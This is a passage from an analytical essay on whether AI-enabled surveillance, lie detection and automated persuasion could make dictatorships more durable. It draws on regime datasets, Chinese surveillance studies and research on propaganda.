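This evidence may even weaken his argument. He expected leaders especially to gain power. Geddes and her co-authors call a regime personalist when one man controls policy and appointments and neither a party nor the army can restrain him. The median military or personalist regime lasted eight years, compared with 14 for all types. If AI pushes a party dictatorship towards one-man rule, past experience suggests that the regime might become more fragile, at least until the technology makes up for what the party used to do. This is only a correlation, and personalist regimes are common in poor countries with weak institutions, which might have been unstable under any ruler. Still, anyone who expects regimes to last longer because leaders gain power over their own elites needs to explain why the past pattern won't hold.

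The dataset also suggests that personalist rulers would want such tools most. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of them went into exile, to prison or to their deaths after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A ruler with those prospects has strong reason to buy whatever might keep him in office. He also has little reason to negotiate, and force brought down more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell.

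Geddes and her colleagues also compared their figures for single regimes with the number of years a country goes without democracy, whoever rules it. On one common measure, the median unbroken stretch of autocracy was 28 years, twice the median for a single regime. The longer figure may be more relevant to AI, because a secret police force often scatters when its regime falls, but a network of cameras and a database of everyone's contacts would still be there for the next ruler.

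### Who removes dictators

In the agenda, Dafoe mostly described a contest between rulers and the public. Milan Svolik had already tested this view of dictatorship against the careers of several hundred dictators in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) and found it badly incomplete.

Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He left out leaders who died naturally or who left office through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, because those departures may have been voluntary. The list had 316 leaders, and he could establish how 303 of them fell.

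| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik called all 205 insider removals coups, using the word for any forced removal by members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces. He included Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964, although it was not a military takeover. Removal by insiders was still the most common way for leaders to fall when he excluded those who had lasted less than a year.

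Even the uprisings often depended on people inside the regime. In December 1989 a crowd of roughly 100,000 in Bucharest turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu, and protests spread across Romania. He fell after the army refused to keep using force. This was a popular uprising, and Svolik treats it as the classic example, but a loyal army might have saved Ceaușescu.

Svolik's explanation starts from two problems that every dictator faces: controlling the population, and sharing power with the allies who helped him get it, such as generals and party bosses. No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. The allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him. But a rebellion may fail, so they will often let a small grab for power pass, and each successful grab makes the next one easier. In a few cases the ruler becomes so strong that the threat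 disappears. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, unlike contested autocrats, whose allies can still remove them.

His examples of established autocrats include Stalin after the purges, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. None of them was overthrown by his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, and an uprising brought down Gaddafi.

This makes it harder to use the 68% figure against Dafoe, because totalitarian rulers have mostly been established autocrats, or close to it. Hitler's officers tried to kill him in July 1944 and failed, and Mao and Stalin both died in power. A ruler who is already that dominant has less to fear from his colleagues, so a larger share of the threat to his rule comes from foreigners, the public and natural death. Svolik himself noted that the classic studies of totalitarianism, including Friedrich and Brzezinski's, concentrated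 on how elites dominate the masses. Dafoe's emphasis therefore has a respectable precedent, though he didn't cite it.

But Svolik argued that few dictators reach that point. AI's most important effect might be to help more of them do so. A ruler who could tell which of his generals were wavering could make his early grabs for power with much less risk. The phrase "especially leaders" comes closer to this possibility than anything in section 4.1, where the only insiders Dafoe mentioned were military officers and personnel.

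Svolik's theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. He thought that secrecy among the elite was dangerous for the regime, since allies who cannot see what the ruler is doing may suspect a power grab and move against him unnecessarily. Politburos and ruling councils help because they meet regularly under known rules, so everyone would notice if the ruler broke them. Surveillance might have the same effect and make shared rule more stable if the whole politburo saw the results, but it would help the ruler destroy shared rule if only he saw them. So a regime's future could depend on who sees the results, a question that does not arise if one thinks of "the state" as a single actor watching its citizens.

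### Uprisings after the Cold War

Svolik's totals combine 63 years, so they don't show how the ways autocrats lost power changed over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended his data to 2012. They found that the share of autocrats who left office through revolt had tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4% to 12%, and had reached one in four in 2010–2012. Among autocrats who lost power, the share removed by coup fell from about half in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10% in the last decade they studied.

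These percentages are not comparable with Svolik's because they are shares of all exits from office, including elections, term limits and natural deaths, while Svolik counted only forced exits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also defined coups more narrowly, as seizures of power by the military. In a second essay, *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, they noted that insider-led ousters of all kinds, including decisions "behind closed doors", still outnumbered revolts. The one-in-four figure comes from only three years, which included the Arab uprisings and the fall of four long-serving rulers.

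Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offered several reasons for the decline in coups. Military regimes, where coups are the usual way of changing leaders, made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but under 10% by 2014. Western governments had also begun to suspend aid after coups, which made seizing power less profitable. To explain the rise in revolts, they pointed to social media, which made it easier for people to show their discontent and find others who shared it, though dictators could use the same technology to track their opponents.

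Revolts also matter out of proportion to their number, because democracy followed 45% of those that removed an autocrat but only 10% of successful coups. Most coups replace the leader but leave the country under a dictatorship. If 100 autocrats left office, 12 through revolts and ten through coups, those rates would yield five or six democracies from the revolts and one from the coups.

The best-known research on mass protest was also available. In the 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought regime change, the end of a foreign occupation or secession. The major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth argued that peaceful campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, which makes soldiers and officials more likely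 to change sides. In their account, as in Romania, a movement wins largely by dividing the people a ruler depends on.

Their data have a serious weakness for Dafoe's purposes, because they include only movements that reached a noticeable size. If the police arrest the organisers after the third meeting, the dataset doesn't record a failed campaign. Dafoe feared that AI would let a state stop movements this early. Surveillance could therefore prevent most campaigns from forming while the success rate of the rest stayed at 53%, or even rose.

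### Newer figures

Research since 2018 supports Dafoe's attention to the public more than Svolik's totals alone do. Democracy Digest reported estimates by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright that mass protest had become the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime. They also found that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then. They linked this increase to regimes learning to use digital tools against protesters.

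The rise in dictatorships' typical lifespan from ten years to 25 is weak evidence that technology makes them robust. No regime founded after 2000 could have reached the age of 25 at the time of the estimate, so the figure must include long-lived regimes that began well before digital tools spread. Military regimes, which fail at about 13% a year, had also become rare, and their decline would raise the typical lifespan even if every other kind of regime stayed as fragile as before.

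In 2014, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected communication technology to make protest easier and perhaps increase the number of revolts. Their emphasis had shifted a few years later, when they and Wright explained how autocrats used technology to stay in power. Both claims may be right, since a tool can help protesters until governments learn to use it. But if specialists with the best data available could not predict a few years ahead whether social media would help protesters or governments more, those data are unlikely to settle the question for AI.

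Chenoweth updated the figures on protest in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones. This is consistent with the growing share of autocrats who fall to revolts, because there were also many more campaigns. Governments may have become better at surviving protest, as Dafoe feared, though Chenoweth also blamed the movements, which had become smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations.

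The data on regimes have also grown. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) says that roughly 40% of the world's countries are dictatorships. The data behind the book, described on the project's web page, *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, track how features of each regime change over time and include a measure of how personalist it is. Researchers can use such data to check whether a regime becomes more fragile as one person takes control, which is a better test than comparing regimes that differ in many other ways.

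Counts of autocracies depend heavily on definitions, so they are hard to compare across projects, but the general trend since 2018 is fairly clearly toward autocracy. Fortune (2026) cited the latest report from V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's political systems. The report found that democracy has fallen back to levels last seen in 1978 and that there are now 92 autocracies, many of which are becoming more repressive.

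### What past dictatorships can tell us about new technology

None of these datasets includes a ruler with reliable lie detection or an army of machines, but they still bear on Dafoe's argument. They provide a starting rate of about 5% a year, and anyone who forecasts greater durability has to argue for a lower one. They also help identify which dangers a given tool would remove. For example, a camera network that ends street protest would not have saved Khrushchev, because his own colleagues removed him.

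The datasets are much less useful for estimating how large the effect would be. Svolik's table shows how rulers fell despite the precautions they took at the time, which included a great deal of repression. Uprisings may be rare because dictators spend so much on preventing them, so their rarity doesn't show that the threat is unimportant. If AI did that work cheaply, a ruler could spend the savings on buying his generals' loyalty, so a tool aimed at the public would also protect him from insiders.

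Another difficulty is that few regimes have been totalitarian. The datasets cover authoritarian regimes in general, which fits the phrase "reinforced authoritarianism" in Dafoe's Stanford abstract better than the agenda's "robust totalitarianism". Geddes and her colleagues have no separate category for totalitarian rule. Their dominant-party group includes both communist Poland and Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which held power for most of the twentieth century without trying to control every part of its citizens' lives.

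Single cases cannot supply the missing evidence. North Korea's regime has survived for 78 years, but a regime with a 3.8% risk of collapse every year would have about one chance in 20 of lasting that long. Among 280 such regimes, one could probably be found that had lasted that long by chance.

The deeper limitation is that every ruler in these data depended on human informers, soldiers and workers, who could refuse. This is true of all 4,587 observations, each of one country in one year, that Geddes and colleagues used to calculate their failure rates, and of Svolik's count of insider removals. The old rates would still be a reasonable guide if machines took over only part of the work, such as sorting through the informers' reports, but a poor one if machines replaced the informers and soldiers too.

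## How could surveillance and lie detection keep a ruler in power?

Section 4.1.2 of the agenda has one paragraph on surveillance. In it, Dafoe argued that the records people leave behind incidentally, including the signals their phones send to nearby wireless networks, would plausibly shift power to governments and so strengthen authoritarian systems.

A government that knows more about its citizens is not automatically harder to overthrow. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one of the densest networks of informers in history, yet the regime collapsed within months in 1989. To show how better information helps rulers stay in power, Dafoe needed an account of what rulers don't know and how their ignorance endangers them. Economists and political scientists had developed one well before 2018.

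### Why revolts are hard to start

Most people who want to be rid of a dictator will not protest alone, because a lone protester is likely to be imprisoned. In a crowd of half a million, each protester is fairly safe and the protest might succeed. Economists call this a coordination problem, because each person's decision depends on how many others will protest, and nobody knows that number in advance.

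Imagine a town of 100 people who all dislike the regime. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is out, a third once two are out, and so on up to the last, who will join once the other 99 are out. The whole town ends up protesting. But if the police arrest the fifth person the night before, only four people protest, because the next person is waiting for five to be out. That one arrest shrinks the protest from 100 people to four, even though the town is as unhappy as before.

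Real towns are less sensitive to a single arrest than this example. If every person had a counterpart who needed the same number of companions before joining in, arresting one person would not stop the others, and the police would have to arrest both of the people willing to go first. But surveillance also frightens people whom the police never arrest. If that fear makes everyone want one more companion than before, nobody will go first, so nobody will act.

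The economist Timur Kuran added that people cannot see how close their neighbours are to joining. In a dictatorship they hide their political views because showing them is dangerous, which he called preference falsification. Everyone applauds, so everyone concludes that the others are content, and a regime that most of its subjects despise can look solid for decades. When some small event brings out the first few people, others discover how many agree with them, and the regime may fall in weeks. *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the East European revolutions, cites a survey that asked East Germans, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, and about three quarters said that it had taken them completely by surprise.

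Organisers help people past this problem by setting a time and place and persuading each person that others will come. Police take very little risk when they detain six organisers the week before a protest, but trying to break up a crowd of 100,000 may cause a massacre or a mutiny. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei called detaining people in advance "preventive repression" and treated it as central to how China uses surveillance.

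The same technology also helps the organisers, since phones and social media let scattered people learn how many others share their views. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) built a game-theoretic model that includes both effects and in which the government can repress a movement before it forms. They concluded that advances in technology may, on balance, strengthen authoritarian control. Their model shows that this outcome is possible, but estimating the size of the effect would require data.

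### What dictators cannot find out

When people falsify their preferences, they mislead the ruler as well as everyone else. The more they fear him, the less they tell him, so he cannot know whether the support he sees is real. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. It leaves the ruler insecure, so he spends heavily on police and favours, probably more than he would if he knew whom to fear.

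In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, Xu (2020) predicts that a dictator who gains better surveillance will arrest more people and spend less on the public. In Xu's account, the dictator faces a few radicals, who might organise a protest, and many moderates, who might join one. If he could tell them apart, he would jail the radicals, which is cheap. Because he can't, he gives everyone benefits, such as clinics and pensions, so that the moderates won't join the radicals. Once surveillance lets the police identify the radicals, he can jail them and cut the benefits.

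The passive traces Dafoe describes are harder to fake than speech. A person can feign support by applauding at a meeting, but keeping up the pretence in every search, purchase, journey and phone call for years takes much more effort. Someone who suddenly stops leaving traces may also attract attention.

Such traces reveal less about the ruler's own circle. Generals and ministers have good reasons to meet, telephone one another and discuss troop movements, so a conspiracy can look like ordinary work. They also know which lines the security service taps, and some of them oversee the tapping. The ruler mainly needs to know what these people intend, which he could learn with a working lie detector. Insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who fell by force, so this would address his greatest danger.

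A lie detector might even prevent a plot from forming. A plotter has to sound out potential allies before he can recruit them. If all senior officers face a test on Friday that asks whether anyone has talked to them about replacing the president, an officer he approaches must either report the conversation or try to lie without being detected. Because of that risk, many plotters would never start the conversation.

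Watching the public may also protect a ruler from his officers, though less directly. Xu suggested that a ruler who stops protests early relies less on military force, which lowers the risk of a military takeover.

All of this assumes the ruler can trust whoever runs the equipment. A security chief who controls the lie detector could pass his friends and fail his rivals.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

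Suppose a government tests 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the regime. The test catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 organisers and 99,990 other people, so only about 1% of the roughly 101,000 people flagged are organisers.

The ruler then gives the same test to 500 insiders, ten of whom are plotting against him. It flags practically all ten plotters and about five of the 490 loyal insiders, so about two thirds of those flagged are guilty. This share is higher than before only because plotters are more common in this group, at one in 50 instead of one in 10,000.

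The table adds a weaker test, which catches 75% of the guilty and clears 75% of the innocent.

| Who takes the test | Accuracy | People flagged | Share of them who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million adults, 1,000 of them organisers | 99% | about 101,000 | 1% |
| 500 insiders, 10 of them plotters | 99% | about 15 | 67% |
| 10 million adults, 1,000 of them organisers | 75% | about 2.5 million | 0.03% |
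| 500 insiders, 10 of them plotters | 75% | 130 | 6% |

A ruthless ruler might not care about the innocent people on the list. Jailing 101,000 people means jailing one adult in a hundred, and dictators have done worse. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese authorities watch the Uyghur population in Xinjiang by combining biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores. According to widely cited estimates, the state has held about a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps there.

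The police can visit the people on the list, stop them from boarding trains, or just watch them more closely, so a ruler doesn't have to jail them all. If each name took one working day to check, 400 officers could check all 101,000 in about a year, and a police state can spare that many officers.

False alarms also weaken deterrence less than the 1% figure suggests. That figure is the share of flagged people who are organisers, but an ordinary citizen cares more about their own chance of being flagged. Becoming an organiser raises that chance from 1% to 99%, which is a very good reason to stay out of politics.

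The police can also shorten the list by giving everyone on it a second test. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 1,980 people remain, and half of them are organisers. In practice the errors will often be related, because whatever made an innocent person look suspicious the first time, such as a cousin abroad or odd working hours, may do so again.

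A more promising method is to start from a known activist and test only that person's contacts. If five of 200 contacts are fellow organisers, the 99% test flags about seven people, and five of them are organisers. The maps of social networks that Dafoe mentions could therefore matter as much as the cameras, because the police could use them to decide whom to test.

False alarms are fewer among insiders but may be more dangerous to the ruler. If the test is 99% accurate and its errors are independent, a loyal general who takes it every month has an 11% chance of failing at least once in a year and a 70% chance over ten years. If failure means prison or death, the risk of a false alarm gives him a reason to join a plot.

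### Evidence from China

Most of the evidence on digital surveillance comes from China, where local governments adopted it at different times and often published the contracts for it. Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance programme that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

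About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 had not, so Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Spending on police and courts rose by 11.6% more in counties with the finished system, or 3.6% more under a method that probably understates the effect. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in those counties. The shortfall in spending on the public was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the cost of more policing doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

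The second phase brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties in three waves. These counties then detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled.

Xu's results fit the theory, but they measure what the police did, not whether the regime became safer. They also concern databases and cameras more than AI, since the spending data end in 2007 and the data on prisoners in 2017. By 2017 the gap in detentions between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggested that either the police had already arrested most dissidents or the dissidents had learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for the regime's future, and the data cannot show which is correct.

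Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected 9,267 episodes of unrest that news media had reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with local purchases of facial-recognition technology, including 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

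This made it harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places that buy facial recognition tend to have unrest, so a simple comparison might suggest that the technology causes protest. The four economists therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. An algorithm chose the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest, and several of these included thunder. The economists then checked whether such conditions led to less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition.

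Security authorities' purchases of facial recognition suppressed unrest. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, or by about half where the authorities had also bought cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

This is the most direct evidence for Dafoe's claim about surveillance, but the effect is modest and somewhat uncertain. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it is firmer when the economists control for population. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. The purchases were not random, as the weather was, so the places that bought most may have differed in some way the economists did not measure. They also do not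 think China's stability comes primarily from AI, though they add "(yet)".

Beraja and his colleagues also found that repression helped the industry. Firms that won a security contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including commercial products, and became more likely to export. If each wave of unrest leads to better tools for suppressing the next, a regime's yearly risk of falling could keep shrinking, which would be necessary for it to last forever. The data cover only seven years, far too few to show whether that happens.

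*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, also finds that identifying people matters more than filming them. It locates cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compares their positions with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, and some protests appear to have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away.

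Surveillance systems still need people to act on what they find. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each monitor a group of households and settle local disputes, but who may skip patrols or file false reports. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes a study in which the sociologist Han Zhang and his team used 51,611 procurement contracts to examine cities that began tracking these workers with GPS, body cameras and live photographs from their rounds. They found that protests became less frequent in those cities. Surveillance therefore seems to help a dictator learn what his own officials are doing, at least at the lowest level. Location tracking can show whether a grid worker is on patrol, but it reveals little about whether a general is loyal.

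Chen and Zhan argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (2025) that surveillance makes ordinary citizens follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as people get used to it and reconsider how risky it is to disobey.

Recorded protest in China has increased. The Tibetan Review, citing Sky News, reported more than 5,000 incidents in 2025 and a 48% rise over the first 11 months. The count comes from the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House that searches Chinese social media for protests. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Freedom House recorded 60% more wage protests than a year earlier. Homeowner disputes made up a record 36% of all events in the second quarter, according to Freedom House (2026).

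These figures show that heavy surveillance has not ended protest, but they are weak evidence that surveillance doesn't work. The economy slowed over the same period, and nobody knows how many protests there would have been without the cameras. Also, most of the protesters want their wages or their flats and have no plan to remove the Communist Party. A dictator has more to fear when people with different complaints join together, as they did in China in November 2022.

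### The case for limits

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use those protests as a main piece of evidence in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They argue that any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off, and that no cut-off is safe, because a low one angers the many innocent people it catches and a high one misses real opponents. Because dissidents are rare, even an accurate system produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian maintain that no amount of computing power can change this.

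They give two more reasons to doubt that better software will help. Citizens adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last month's behaviour predicts today's poorly. Local officials, whose careers depend on looking successful, also hide or invent trouble to match what their superiors want to hear.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's leading example is the health code, which gave people in China a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic and restricted the movements of those with red. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about frozen savings. That November, anger at lockdowns led to demonstrations in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. The government lifted many restrictions on 7 December, but the authorities also detained or pressured some protesters.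 Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of swing "threshold whiplash". They also cite Iran, where cameras that detect women without a hijab failed to enforce the dress code and did not prevent the mass uprising of January 2026.

Their arithmetic is correct, but it proves less than they claim. The result depends on the rate of false alarms, which better software can lower. If the test above wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, half the people on the list would be organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already suspect. Police who start with known suspects and investigate their contacts avoid much of the problem. The argument also doesn't apply well to a ruler's inner circle, where plotters are less rare, and their article treats officials mainly as people who distort the figures.

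The two cases are also ambiguous. The health code was a quarantine system, so its failures are weak evidence about software that searches for dissidents. Both regimes also survived. By their account, Iran's government relied on live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. This supports their view that surveillance cannot prevent every uprising, but it also shows that a regime can survive an uprising if enough armed men obey orders.

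Carrozza and colleagues reached a similar view of China two months later. They argue that surveillance makes it harder to organise but does not remove people's reasons for doing so, such as unpaid wages and seized land. One of them, Kevin Slaten, leads research at the China Dissent Monitor, so their evidence that protest is rising is not independent of the Monitor's figures. They also stress that China had a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police long before it had AI. Pei goes further and, according to Cheung's summary, thinks Chinese authoritarianism depends more on this network than on facial recognition. If so, the software may achieve much less in countries that lack such a network. But Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the greatest difference in those countries, because a government can now buy much of the surveillance system ready-made.

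The software is also limited by the data it learns from. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem": people who fear punishment censor themselves, so the more a state represses, the less its data reveal about dissent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that Chinese users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade the censors.

Uncensored data offers a way round this. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be (2023)* reports that in Yang's simulations, more censored data hardly improved the model, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly. Free countries thus supply some of the data that makes censorship elsewhere more effective. A totalitarian world government, the case that worried Caplan most, would eventually have no new data of this kind.

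Large language models may weaken the limit further, because they have learned from vast amounts of uncensored text and can often work out what a new euphemism means from its context. People doing surveillance work have begun to use them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant (2026)* reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used its chatbot to debug a tool for monitoring social media and to analyse screenshots announcing a protest for Uyghur rights.

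### Lie detection in 2026

None of these studies tested lie detection, although Dafoe mentioned it in at least five places and listed it first among the tools in his entry on robust totalitarianism. As of 2026, lie detection appears to be the least developed of those tools.

People are poor at spotting lies. A review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Polygraphs, which record breathing, sweating and pulse, do better. But a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that they were too inaccurate for the government to rely on when screening its employees for spies.

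AI has so far improved lie detection modestly in published tests. iBorderCtrl, a project that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019, used an animated border guard to question travellers while software analysed their faces. In an early trial with 32 volunteers, the system was correct about three quarters of the time. Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on short written statements, and it told true statements from false ones 67% of the time.

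The volunteers in such experiments have little to lose. A general who has told the same lie for years, with his life at stake, may behave differently, and a loyal general may be just as frightened of the machine as a guilty one. Even if a test with 75% accuracy worked equally well on both, it would flag 130 of the 500 insiders, and a ruler who acted on every result would lose about a quarter of his elite to catch seven or eight plotters.

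These tests all predate the strongest models of 2026, so they don't show the limit of what AI can do. But a more capable model would still need some sign of lying to detect, and psychologists have not found any expression, gesture or tone of voice that reliably accompanies it. Developers would also need many recordings of people telling serious lies, with proof of which statements were false. A dictatorship could record its interrogations, but confessions under torture are bad evidence of who was lying.

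Checking what people say against other records would be easier. Suppose a minister claims to have spent Tuesday evening at home. Software with access to phone location data for him, his driver and his colleagues might show that he was at a general's house, without analysing his face. This requires only the passive traces that Dafoe described and a ruler with the power to collect them, not a scientific breakthrough. It would expose lies about meetings and money, but not what the minister privately thinks of the ruler.

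An inaccurate lie detector might help a ruler if officials believed it worked. Polygraph examiners obtain some confessions from people who think the machine is about to expose them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a similar "panopticon bluff" in mass surveillance, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff weakens when people see the system make mistakes. Insiders would probably notice the mistakes sooner than the public, since some of them would be buying and running the machine.

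Dafoe observed that an effective and trusted lie detector could encourage people to be more sincere or to delude themselves. An official who has to pass a loyalty test every month, for example, has a strong reason to convince himself that he is loyal. While it lasted, that self-deception would serve the ruler almost as well as sincere loyalty.

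## Could automated persuasion keep a population loyal?

Dafoe's agenda refers to persuasion as "social manipulation" in its entry on robust totalitarianism, as "scalable and effective persuasion" in its paragraph on repression, and as "mass-persuasion" in a list of new strategic capabilities that also includes air combat and cyber-operations. He was more concrete in the podcast, where he told Wiblin and Harris that much of the money in advertising research goes into working out how to make individuals buy a product or "feel differently about something". He imagined a state sending tailored messages of this kind to possible opponents and allies.

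Dafoe never explained how persuasion would keep a regime in power. The link isn't obvious, since people can despise their government for decades without overthrowing it, and officers have overthrown popular leaders. Research on propaganda suggests three ways persuasion might work. A ruler can change what people believe, so that fewer of them want him gone. He can distract or divide his opponents, so that they never act together. Or he can use propaganda to show how strong he is, so that people obey even if they don't believe it.

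### Changing what people believe

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many recent dictators have survived mainly by appearing competent. They contrast these rulers with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who combined terror with an ideology that demanded devotion.

Guriev and Treisman (2020) formalised the idea in *A theory of informational autocracy*. In their model, citizens cannot see directly whether their leader is competent, so they judge from their living standards, state propaganda, and what a well-informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or favours for the elite, but the taxes that fund this spending lower living standards and so make him look less competent. If AI made propaganda cheaper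 or more convincing, he could tax citizens less and still look more competent.

The historical record fits this account fairly well. Among dictators who took office in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% were responsible for more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. Guriev and Treisman also found the gap in knowledge that their theory requires. Highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of the government in democracies, but tend to be more critical of it in autocracies. This doesn't prove that persuasion replaced violence, and Guriev and Treisman also credit rising education and the human rights movement.

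Their theory applies better to robust rule than to totalitarian rule. A ruler who wants to look like an able manager has good reason to avoid mass arrests and compulsory ideology, because open brutality would damage that image. So if AI made this kind of persuasion more effective, some dictatorships might become both more durable and less totalitarian. A totalitarian ruler would need to change what people value, which is much more ambitious than convincing them that the economy is well managed.

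Experience can also undercut persuasion. In an earlier model, described in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent ruler's reputation can grow even while living standards fall, but he survives only if economic shocks are not too large. Suppose a slump bad enough to discredit him comes once every 25 years on average, a risk of 4% a year. If better propaganda meant that only a once-in-50-years slump would discredit him, the regime's half-life would double from 17 years to 34, but a big enough slump would still bring it down.

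### Distracting and dividing opponents

A ruler doesn't have to persuade people who dislike him if he can stop them from acting together. The best evidence that a government has tried this comes from China, where officials direct people to pose as ordinary citizens and post comments online. Many Chinese people call these commenters the "50-cent party", after a rumour about their pay.

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from them. Most of the posts cheered for China, the party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and the writers coordinated their timing. Almost none of the writers argued with critics of the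 government, though the researchers, like most journalists and scholars, had expected them to. Extrapolating to the whole country, King and colleagues estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

That total depends heavily on one district, although a survey of suspected writers elsewhere supported the method, and an editorial in a state-owned newspaper seemed to confirm the findings. King and colleagues connect the posts to their earlier research on censorship, which found that Chinese censors allow a great deal of criticism but remove discussion that could bring people onto the streets. Cheerful posts may serve the same purpose. They don't need to change the mind of someone angry about a land seizure if they keep him from discovering that thousands of others are angry too. But King and colleagues inferred this purpose from the posts and did not measure whether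 the posts distracted anyone.

Distraction can make people more satisfied with a regime without deceiving them. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden, where the signal was too weak. They found that the viewers were more satisfied with the communist regime, probably because the programmes entertained them, but the regime still fell in 1989.

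AI would make fabricated posts extremely cheap. If each post took 100 tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and a million tokens cost a dollar, a language model could write China's 448 million posts for about $45,000. But China could already afford human writers in 2013, so the saving matters more to poorer governments. Software can also reply to each person separately and keep up the conversation for months, which may be the larger change.

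A state could also use automated persuasion to divide people. From the 1970s the Stasi used what it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition, against dissidents. Officers forged letters, spread rumours about affairs and made group members suspect one another of informing. Each target took skilled staff a great deal of time. Given a group's messages, a language model could imitate its members and look for quarrels to inflame, and a state could run thousands of such operations at once. This use is probably the closest match to Dafoe's phrase "social manipulation", and it would make the network maps he mentioned more useful. It is also the hardest use to study, because a successful operation looks like an ordinary falling-out.

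### Obedience without belief

The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that propaganda can work even when it seems too clumsy for anyone to believe. A government that can fill every classroom and television channel with the same dull message shows that it has money, staff and control. Citizens who laugh at the message may still conclude that the government would crush a protest.

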